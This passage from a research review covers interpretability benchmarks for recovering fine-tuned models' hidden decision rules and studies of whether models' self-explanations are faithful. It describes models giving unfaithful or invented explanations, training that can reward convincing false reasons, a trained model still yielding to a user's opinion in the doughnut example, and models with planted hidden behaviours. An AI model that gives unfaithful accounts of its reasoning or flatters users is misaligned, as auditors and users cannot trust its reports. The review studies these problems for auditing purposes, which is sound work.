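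Sometimes the evaluator also fails to use a field that the tool has found. In one depth-three example, a model's decision about cars depended on drivetrain, horsepower and colour. These three fields had the highest average RelP scores, in that order, but GPT-5.1 left out horsepower and wrote that the model approves white cars with front-wheel drive. This rule fitted most of the ten cases and correctly predicted 75% of the others. GPT-5.1 may have left out horsepower partly because the instructions in this run told it to start with a simple rule and add conditions only if needed.

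### Rules that are simpler than their depth

Many of the rules are also simpler than their depth suggests. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the car models with no explanation training. For each model, they searched for the single-field rule that best predicted its answers to all 100 test cases.

| Depth | Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | Rules that one field reproduces exactly |
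|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

Half of the depth-two rules depend on only one field because the researchers assigned the answers to the leaves at random. A depth-two tree has four leaves. To balance the answers, two leaves must give yes and two must give no, which can be arranged in six ways. Two of these put both yeses on the same side of the first test, so the second field never matters. Another two make the answer depend only on the second field if both branches use the same threshold for it. In the remaining two, both fields always matter because the answer depends on whether their conditions agree.

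The good results at depth two are therefore less impressive than they seem. Every method did better on simpler rules, and the methods' accuracy had a rank correlation of between 0.46 and 0.78 with the accuracy of the best one-field rule. One depth-three tree reduced to "yes if the car is used", and all nine methods that Wang and colleagues tested recovered it exactly. Another depended on brand, price and number of seats, and the methods averaged 63% on it.

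Zhong and colleagues varied each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted it as part of the rule only if this changed the model's output more than 1% of the time. Unneeded fields in the tree should therefore not distort field F1.

At depths three and four, a rule based on one well-chosen field would often have scored higher than the rule GPT-5.1 wrote. For the depth-three car models, the best one-field rules scored 80.3%, while RelP scored 72.3%. The comparison favors the one-field rules, because Wang and colleagues chose them using all 100 answers. Still, it shows that a method can score 70% or 80% without recovering most of a three-field rule.

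Results from a single run are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP method five times on a depth-three model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule almost every time. No run found horsepower, and three of the five rules, including the most accurate one, relied on price, which was not in the true rule. Averages over many models are much more stable, but an evaluator studying one model would have to repeat the analysis and could still be misled.

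### The effect of more cases

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3, 5, 20 and 50 cases. With three cases, RelP beat the cases alone by about ten points when explanations were false or missing. With ten cases, its lead was about four or five points. As the number of cases grew, all methods improved and the gaps between them narrowed, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

This is what one would expect if RelP mainly helps identify fields. With three cases, many fields fit the answers equally well, so a hint about which ones matter is very useful. With more cases, the answers alone rule out most of the wrong fields. Truthful explanations also helped most when there were few cases, and even then gave a high field F1.

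Fifty random cases would reach about 15.4 of the 16 leaves in a depth-four tree, while ten would reach about 7.6. But even with fifty, only about six cases would reach each test at the bottom, so its threshold would remain imprecise.

An evaluator could learn more from the same number of cases by choosing them, for example by repeatedly halving the range that contains a threshold. *Pando* does not allow this, because every method must use the same random cases. The results therefore show how much each method adds to a small random sample, and a good investigator with free access to the model might do much better at depth four. Zhong and colleagues list adaptive questioning as a natural next step.

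### Why gradients helped and other readouts did not

To find out why the internal methods performed so differently, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores these methods gave to the five two-valued fields in the car models. They split the variation in the scores into the parts explained by which field was scored, what value it had, and whether it was part of the model's rule.

| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
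|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradients | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Whether a field is in the rule explains more than half of the variation in RelP's scores. For example, a car's colour scored 10.0 on average in models that used it and 1.8 in models that did not. The logit lens mostly gave high scores to the same fields regardless of the rule.

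The researchers explain this by distinguishing what a model represents from what it does. To read a description of a car, a model has to represent the car's condition, even if condition doesn't affect the decision. In one sparse autoencoder readout, descriptions of the active features mentioned condition an average of 123 times per case when it was in the rule and 110 times when it was not. They never mentioned colour in either situation. Someone reading this output would conclude that condition matters and colour doesn't, regardless of the rule.

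The researchers also used AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each method's scores separated the fields in the rule from the rest of the ten fields. RelP averaged 0.90 and ordinary gradients 0.85, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders scored about 0.50. For colour, the logit lens scored 0.22, so it tended to rank colour higher in models that ignored it than in models that used it.

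Even RelP's scores can be hard to read in a single case. For the white BMW mentioned earlier, which the model approved only because it was used, RelP gave condition a score of 7.85, price 6.82 and year 4.80. In another model, which approved cars that did at most 32 miles per gallon, fuel economy was not among the top four fields for a car that did 25. Fuel economy still had by far the highest average score over the ten cases, because it scored much higher for the cars that the model rejected.

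*Pando* may suit gradients unusually well. Zhong and colleagues note that each field corresponds to a few specific tokens, so adding up those tokens' scores gives a clear score for the field. In ordinary text, a criterion such as "sounds dishonest" has no such tokens. The benchmark also defines a relevant field as one whose value changes the output, which is close to what a gradient measures. For these reasons, Zhong trusts the finding that other methods failed more than the finding that gradients succeeded.

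However, the failures may also be partly due to the setup, since the researchers did not adapt the logit lens, sparse autoencoders or circuit tracer to the fine-tuned models. Their training method may matter too. Wang and colleagues found that the released car models had lost some of their ability to chat, and retrained all 80 on the same rules, this time using direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to improve as a guide to its rule.

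For one depth-three model, GPT-5.1 inferred a rule based only on price from the original logit-lens output in four of five runs, with an accuracy of 56%. After retraining, the word "BMW" appeared much more prominently in the output when the model rejected a BMW. In four of five runs, GPT-5.1 then included the brand in its rule and scored between 74% and 77%. This example was hand-picked, and the overall pattern is only a correlation. But the example suggests that the logit lens may reveal some information about a rule in one model and not in another that makes the same decisions.

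### What 78 automated attempts added

A method might also fail because nobody has found the right way to present its output. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the evaluator. It started from a combination of prefilled reasons and ordinary gradients, and used only the car models without explanation training. It tested 78 versions in about 25 hours for roughly $600.

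The agent switched to RelP within five minutes. Over the following hours it added a comparison of field values in yes and no cases, and a list of one-field rules that fitted the ten cases well. It also rewrote the instructions to make GPT-5.1 check its rule against every case. It tried and discarded sparse autoencoders, attention weights, the logit lens and other internal signals.

| Models | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, final version | Field F1, RelP | Field F1, final version |
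|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models without explanations | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| Film and policy models without explanations | 79.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| All models with false explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

The gains were small, but they carried over to decisions and explanations the agent had not worked with. Zhong and colleagues conclude that much better results may require new methods. Some of the improvement came from the instructions and the candidate rules, which would have helped even an agent that had only the ten cases and no access to the models' internals.

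Random variation between runs made progress hard to measure. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another, a difference larger than any of the final gains. The agent therefore switched to a test with 40 models.

The search also excluded one of the most promising ideas, which was to change field values and run the model on the altered cases. When the agent proposed this, the researchers told it that new inputs were not allowed. The ban was necessary for a fair comparison, but because of it, the 78 attempts provide little evidence about how well an evaluator could do by experimenting on the model.

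### A program that never looks inside the model

GPT-5.1 may not make the best use of the ten cases, so a tool could beat it without extracting any information from the model's internals that isn't in those cases. A better comparison is a program that Zhong and colleagues call tree voting, which uses only the ten cases and their answers. It generates 200,000 random decision trees of depths one to four and discards every tree that disagrees with any of the ten answers. The remaining trees then vote on each new case.

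| Explanations | Ten cases alone, GPT-5.1 | Tree voting | RelP with GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0% | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 78.5% | 78.7% |

When explanations are false, tree voting almost matches RelP. When models give no explanations, tree voting closes nearly half of the gap between the ten cases alone and RelP. Much of RelP's apparent accuracy advantage could therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 find patterns already in the cases.

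Tree voting has an unfair advantage, however. Its designers built in the fact that the rule is a decision tree of depth four or less, while GPT-5.1 had to consider any kind of rule. Few evaluators would know this about a model that somebody else had trained. If the true rule were a weighted sum, tree voting would search among the wrong kind of rules.

RelP is also clearly better at identifying fields. Without explanations, its field F1 was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for tree voting and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with the ten cases alone. At depth four, the scores were 56.7%, 45.0% and 34.0%. With false explanations, its lead over tree voting shrank to about five points.

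RelP's advantage also depends on how the models were trained. In the car models with no explanation training, RelP beat the ten cases alone by 6.3 points when training used many sentence patterns, but by only 2.2 points when the models were trained and tested on a single fixed sentence. When the fields were laid out as a list, RelP led by 5.2 points, but ordinary gradients did slightly better than RelP.

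Researchers could measure how much the internals add to predictions by also giving RelP's scores to the tree-voting program, so that it favoured trees that use high-scoring fields. Any improvement would then be much harder to attribute to a poor reading of the ten cases.

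## Whether models consult their own criteria or guess plausible ones

In *Pando*, prefilled explanations were accurate when Zhong and colleagues had trained the models on true reasons. That accuracy doesn't show how the models produced the explanations. A model trained on thousands of cases with answers and true reasons could learn to apply the rule and, separately, learn which reasons to write. Its reasons would then match its decisions only because it learned both from the same examples.

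If the safety-policy model correctly reports that it checks for low oversight, it may have drawn on the same internal information that produced its answer. It may instead have repeated a separate description of itself that it stored during training. Or it may have guessed, since most people would expect a safety policy to depend on oversight.

Whether a model consults its own criteria or guesses plausible ones matters mainly when nobody can compare its report with its choices. Guessing gets ordinary criteria right but misses strange ones, which auditors most need to find. A stored description of a criterion can also go out of date, because only a report that depends on the criterion itself will reliably change with it.

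Fine-tuning experiments can't easily distinguish these cases. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Morris and Plunkett describe how changing a model can make its report of an internal state accurate even if that state doesn't cause the report. For example, training on Macbeth's condo choices could give a model both a tendency to choose high ceilings for Macbeth and a separate belief that Macbeth likes them.

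### A model's own explanations against another model's

If self-explanations are only good guesses, another model should be able to guess just as well. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family, took replacements only from other families, and excluded observers from either model's family. The table gives the normalized simulatability gain for each family, with 95% intervals for the difference in percentage points.

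| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Advantage of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The advantage is consistent but small. Other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so another model that saw the question and the answer could supply most of what made the explanations useful.

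Some of the advantage may also come from the reasoning that models in four of the five families can write before they answer. These models could draw on that text when they explained themselves, while the outside model could not. The Gemma 3 models don't reason first and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection.

The same result could arise in other ways. The researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that comes first can influence the answer, so it may help an observer predict the model even if it began as a guess. A model's guesses may also resemble its decisions because both come from the same associations. If a model strongly associates low pay with quitting, it will tend to predict that badly paid employees leave, and it will also readily guess low pay as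 the reason for its prediction.

However, the comparison may understate how much information models have about themselves. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's internal values as it read the question, and others used a different model's. The two kinds performed about equally well over all questions. But two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions, so one model's internal values also predicted the other's success well. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own values gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths.

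Mayne and colleagues' averages probably also include many cases in which any sensible model would use the same criteria. Their comparison would be more revealing if it covered only related cases on which the two models disagree. Ashuach and colleagues' classifiers read a model's internal values directly, so their result shows that the model contains private information about its answers, but not that it can put that information into words.

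### Predicting one's own answers

Mayne and colleagues adapted their comparison from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to predict their own answers. One question gave the model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of what it would write next. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on datasets that neither had seen in training. The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning.

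| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of that model | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one of them being more capable. Giving a model more than 10,000 examples barely improved its predictions of the other.

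To test whether the models had memorised facts about themselves, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would say. On prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had been relying on memorised facts, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

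Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write, then picking out the second character. This would also explain why the models couldn't predict the length of their responses, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write was positive. These all depend on text that is probably too long to work out in one forward pass. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

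Whether simulation counts as introspection is disputed. *Looking Inward* claimed evidence for introspection in its preprint, but the abstract of the published version claims evidence for "privileged access".

For decision criteria, the more serious problem is that simulation produces an answer without a reason. If the safety-policy model predicts that it would say yes, that doesn't establish whether oversight or logging mattered. The model could test this by simulating its answers to cases with one field changed at a time, but Mayne and colleagues (2025) saw no sign of this in the chains of thought they read. Self-prediction therefore shows that a model can have private information about what it will do, but not that it can report why.

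### Better than an outsider at the same cost

The outsider in Binder and colleagues' study could learn from examples but could not run the model it was predicting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less.

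Song and colleagues were answering *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), in which Comşa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition that counts an accurate report as introspection if the state it describes helped to cause it. Song and colleagues object that this would include a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody used on them while they slept, and correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

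Comşa and Shanahan used the example of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. They had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models, and sometimes asked for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. When the researchers compared only clearly high and clearly low settings, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance or than other models that read the same sentences.

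Song and colleagues' standard is hard for reports of decision criteria to meet, because a third party can run the model too. Singh and colleagues point out that the weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment are hidden only from an observer who sees a single conversation. Anyone who can sample many choices can estimate the weights, as the experimenters did. To meet the standard, the model's reports would have to be more accurate than estimates made from its choices with no more computation. The correlation of 0.54 between reported and learned weights doesn't show whether they are. The standard might be easier to meet for rare behaviour. If a criterion affects one conversation in a million, collecting enough choices to find it would take far more computation than asking the model.

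### Private information and self-monitoring

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Second-order computation means that the report comes from an internal representation of another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, illustrates a similar requirement, that a model register an internal state before naming it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may start with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation. The report is accurate and depends on the internal state, but it doesn't meet the requirement.

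Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues to check for privileged access. In that experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was shown sentences with labels calculated from its own internal values, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict one kind of label at least as well from the input embeddings alone, before any of the model's layers had processed them. They then changed how another kind was calculated so that the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the score it would get by always giving the more common label. It had probably been working out the labels from the sentences, as an outsider could.

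Lindsey's own experiment avoids this problem by changing the model's internal values directly. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then on some trials added the pattern of internal values for a concept, such as text in capital letters. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They noticed the injection before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

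Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect the injection itself or only that something is odd. They added trials that left the internal values alone but filled the prompt with claims that the model was obsessed with a concept. The models often mistook these trials for injections, and they couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when "prompt manipulation" was one of the possible answers. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B correctly reported 40% of injections but attributed 38% to the prompt. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because their weights are private.

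Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), found that models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it, and that they then tend to guess common concepts. A similar limitation would make self-reports of little use for finding decision criteria, because a model could notice that something unusual influenced its decision about a car without knowing whether it was the price or the colour.

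Singh and colleagues consider the reported-weights experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. In their terms, it demonstrates privileged access but leaves open whether there is second-order computation, since the model may be retrieving a stored description. The experiment also measures stable preferences, whereas monitoring one's own thinking would mean tracking the computation behind a particular choice. Singh and colleagues judge Binder and colleagues' result similarly, because a model that simulates its answer has private information but doesn't need to represent its own processing.

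An auditor who only wants a model's criteria may not need second-order computation. If a field that strongly influences a "yes" also makes its own name more likely to follow "because", the explanation will be accurate and will change when the criterion does. Such an explanation would fail Singh and colleagues' test for the same reason as the "love" example, but it would still be useful to the auditor, who does need the decision and the report to have a common cause.

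### What differs inside a model that reports accurately

A model can contain information about its own processing that it does not report. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered internal values in eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). Yet in the two models examined most closely, a simple classifier used their internal values to detect the change with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model expressed less confidence in it after a real change.

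Atkinson and colleagues studied a similar gap between deciding and reporting. They call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they count it as introspection only if it is also faithful. To find out what accurate reporting requires, they compared two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 from the training run described earlier, one after 1,000 steps and one after 3,000. Both chose well, but the earlier version's reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25, compared with 0.83 for the later version.

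The researchers had trained the model by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to each of its 64 layers. They removed the adapters one layer at a time from either end and recorded when the choices and reports stopped matching the planted weights. In the later version, the important layers came five or six layers earlier, so the preferences seem to have moved toward the input during training.

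This fits their finding that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reported its preferences more accurately when they trained only its early layers. Training fewer layers might have been enough to help, whichever layers they were, so they also tried training only later layers. The correlation between the model's reports and its choices was then about zero or below.

The pattern held only partly in a second family of models, Gemma 4. Across 15 training configurations, only the 31-billion-parameter model combined accurate choices with accurate reports, and when it did, it too stored its preferences in early layers. But its reports either improved at the same time as its choices, rather than later, or stayed poor.

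Next, Atkinson and colleagues tested whether choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of the model. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character, with one adapter built on the step-1,000 model and the other on the step-3,000 model. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose accurately but the report correlations were below 0.3 for the early adapter and above 0.9 for the later one.

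They used a form of integrated gradients to score how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices, and then to reports. They compared the two sets of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the sets have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36).

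Reports depended most on layer 38 in both the faithful and the unfaithful models. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. An unfaithful model therefore seems to base its reports on a part of the network that has relatively little to do with its choices.

These scores only estimate the effect of each part, so the researchers also switched parts off. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, kept only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

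This is more direct evidence of a common cause than any comparison with an outsider. It also makes it less important whether the model consults a criterion or retrieves a stored fact. The model may well have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", but if that fact drives both the choice and the report, changing it should affect both.

However, the similarity score can't reliably distinguish faithful models from unfaithful ones. The scores varied so much that, if they were normally distributed, a randomly chosen faithful model would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues note that a low score is weak evidence against a report, and suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right answer by an unrelated route.

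The comparison is also confounded. Every faithful model was built on the version with three times as much training, so the extra training might have increased the similarity while something else made the reports accurate. To avoid this problem, the researchers also checked whether the characters that the step-1,000 model reported on most accurately had the highest similarity within that model. The correlation was only 0.197, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.006 to 0.375), and they call it a "sign of life".

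None of these reports involved reasoning beforehand. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. Early in training, the model may therefore have been able to work out preferences that it couldn't report in a single pass, perhaps by thinking through how it would choose. This result comes from a single run, and nobody has shown that reports produced this way share a cause with the model's choices.

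### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence that models consult their own criteria would be an edit that changes a preference without retraining the model. Suppose a model's weight on ceiling height for Macbeth is +90, and researchers alter only the internal values that carry this preference, so that Macbeth's choices now imply −90. If the reported weight also falls to about −90, the report depends on the preference. If it stays at +90, the report comes from a separate description or a guess. Thought injection, which also changes internal values directly, is the only kind of experiment Morris and Plunkett know of that effectively rules out causal bypassing. Atkinson and colleagues' switching experiment comes close to such an edit, but it measured how much of an adapter's effect survived and did not change a particular preference.

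Song and colleagues would want the model's reports compared with an outsider's predictions. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* similarly defines privileged access as an advantage over another model that has equal resources for training and answering, and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. To compare them fairly on decision criteria, researchers would plant unusual rules that common sense could not predict, and let the outsider use as much computation to study the model's choices as the model uses to produce its report. If the model were clearly more accurate across many rules, sceptics would find the result hard to dismiss. If the outsider did about as well, researchers would still need to show that any remaining advantage was negligible, as Ferrara did by calculating an upper limit on how far the models' reports could exceed chance.

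Neither result would satisfy Singh and colleagues, who want evidence of a mechanism for self-monitoring. If a model had an internal feature meaning "my processing is abnormal", they would expect the feature to respond to many kinds of abnormality. They would also expect the model to use it for something beyond the report, such as hedging an answer. Researchers would also have to separate the feature from its usual trigger, for example by producing unusually large internal values without an intervention. Singh and colleagues would count such findings as stronger evidence but not proof, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

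## Whether training makes reports reliable

Developers could try to make accurate self-reports more common by training for them, whether or not such reports count as introspection. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a problem of consistency. A score measures how well a model's description of its behaviour matches its actual behaviour on many inputs, and training raises the score. This needs no outside source of truth, because the model's own behaviour supplies the right answers.

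Training may teach a model to give whatever reports raise its score, even if they are inaccurate. If the scorer can't determine what drove a decision, a convincing but false reason may score as well as the true one. Even a scorer that checks reports against the model's behaviour can reward a shortcut, such as attributing every answer to the user's opinion.

### Training on true weights

Plunkett and colleagues started with the two models that had learned the random preferences of Macbeth, Thor and 98 other agents. They fine-tuned these models again on only 50 example reports, one for each of 50 agents. Each example asked the model to imagine being the agent and say how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and the answer gave that agent's planted weights. They tested the models' reports on the other 50 agents, then repeated this with the two halves swapped and averaged the results.

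They deliberately used the planted weights as the training answers, although the models had learned slightly different ones. The learned weights were probably shifted towards common-sense preferences, such as a preference for larger condos. A model trained to report the learned weights might therefore have improved just by adding common sense to its answers.

Another experiment tested preferences that the researchers had not deliberately given the models. They invented 100 new agents facing new kinds of choices, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. They estimated the weights behind the models' choices and compared these with the weights the models reported, before and after report training on all 100 original agents.

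| Model | Preferences | Correlation before report training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Planted | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Planted | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Already present | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Already present | 0.40 | 0.70 |

After training on reports, GPT-4o-mini's reports accounted for 56% of the variation in the weights of its planted preferences, up from 25%. The tested agents' weights were random and never appeared in the report training, so the models couldn't have learned the answers there. The training must have helped them use information they had already stored.

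The result for existing preferences is more useful, since auditors want to know about criteria that nobody planted, but it is also easier to explain away. A model's untrained preferences about cereal are probably ordinary, so an outsider could often guess them. Report training may have taught the models to express such guesses more precisely.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training carries over from weighted choices to other kinds of decision process, such as a strict rule with thresholds.

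### Introspective coupling

Training a model to explain itself can also change its decisions, so explanations that were true before training may be false afterwards. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that the trained model often describes its new behaviour rather than its old.

They mainly studied Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model answered exam questions with and without a hint. The researchers recorded how removing the hint changed its answers, then trained it to predict these changes. A second term in the training objective penalised it for departing from its original answers:

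loss = explanation error + *λ* × KL(original answers ‖ current answers).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *λ* is the penalty's strength. The penalty reduced the drift in the model's answers but did not eliminate it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training label is "the answer would change". After training, the model answers B both times. If it now reports that removing the hint would change nothing, the report accurately describes its current behaviour but contradicts the label.

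When the label and the model's current behaviour disagreed, the model's report matched the behaviour 79% of the time in the hint task, 82% for moral judgements of stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for whether the user's stated role affected a refusal. Guo and colleagues call this match between report and behaviour introspective coupling.

Without the penalty, coupling failed. The model's answers drifted further, and its reports matched the original model better than the current one. In the hint task, coupling appeared once *λ* reached about 0.005.

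The researchers also generated new labels at every training step and made a randomly selected share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour. At 60% or below, the reports described neither version well.

That threshold doesn't apply to every kind of wrong label. When trained on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy about itself was 69%, down from 88% with its own labels. Llama's labels may have done less harm because they follow a pattern, whereas the other labels were wrong at random. Guo and colleagues also varied the learning rate and found evidence that agreement with the labels doesn't fully explain the results.

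To look for a common cause of the answer and the report, they copied internal values between pairs of questions and measured the effect on each. In the model trained with the penalty, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network. Some correlation is expected because the request for a report contains the original question, but the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

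The reports also reflected newly learned behaviour. While training one model to explain its use of hints, the researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of these questions. A model that had not seen these questions did no better than chance at predicting the first model's behaviour on them.

This is encouraging for developers, who could reuse a fixed set of explanations while other training continues. However, Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and the question always named it. An auditor would therefore have to suspect a cue before asking about it.

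### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the chain of thought itself, and reward it for helping a reader predict the model. The main version works as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and keep a copy without the cue.
2. Have the model reason about both versions and answer them.
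3. Show a second language model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue. Ask it to predict the answer to the other version.
4. If it predicts wrongly, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence outright. Allow up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model towards the reasoning that passed and away from the reasoning that failed, then repeat.

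The basic reward is 1 if the simulator is right and 0 if it is wrong. Hase and Potts also have the simulator predict from the answer alone, and weight examples by whether adding the reasoning changed its prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

They grade the result with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate)).

Recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects, and the false-positive rate is how often it reports an influence that does not exist. A model that reported an influence every time would have perfect recall but a G-mean of zero.

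For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-positive rate below 3%. The training also worked better than any prompt that asked for faithful reasoning, and it helped with cues the model had not seen in training.

In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and says she thinks she wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and called it a minor matter. After training, it wrote that taking the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave in to the user, which this training does not try to prevent.

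The admission correctly states that the user influenced the answer. It is less clear whether the model first reached one verdict and then abandoned it. The rewriting step trained the model to produce such statements, and the simulator only needs the answer the model would have given without the cue. The training could therefore produce reports that give the right criterion with an invented account of how the model applied it.

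The method helped much less on ordinary related questions, such as a copy of a question with "most" changed to "least", where the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict, since a simulator that was not given the reasoning also improved.

The training also barely helped with cues against an option, such as a comment marking one as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option. Training on cues did not carry over to the ordinary related questions either. These failures suggest that the model learned to disclose only particular kinds of influence.

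A smaller study shows that a model can also learn to detect an influence on its decisions without learning to mention it in its explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted single words into questions and fine-tuned models to say whether the word had changed their decision. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between its yes-or-no reports and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54. But when asked to explain its decisions, the model still often failed to mention the influential words.

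The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the model for mentioning the inserted word if and only if the word had changed the decision. The correlation between a word's influence and whether the model mentioned it reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. When they tested the same Llama model on users' opinions instead of inserted words, the correlation was only 0.18.

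### Adapters that bring out hidden behaviour

The methods described so far train the model that has to explain itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a reusable add-on called an adapter. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and planted a different behaviour in each, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter to make any copy it was attached to describe its own planted behaviour. Finally, they trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions over false ones.

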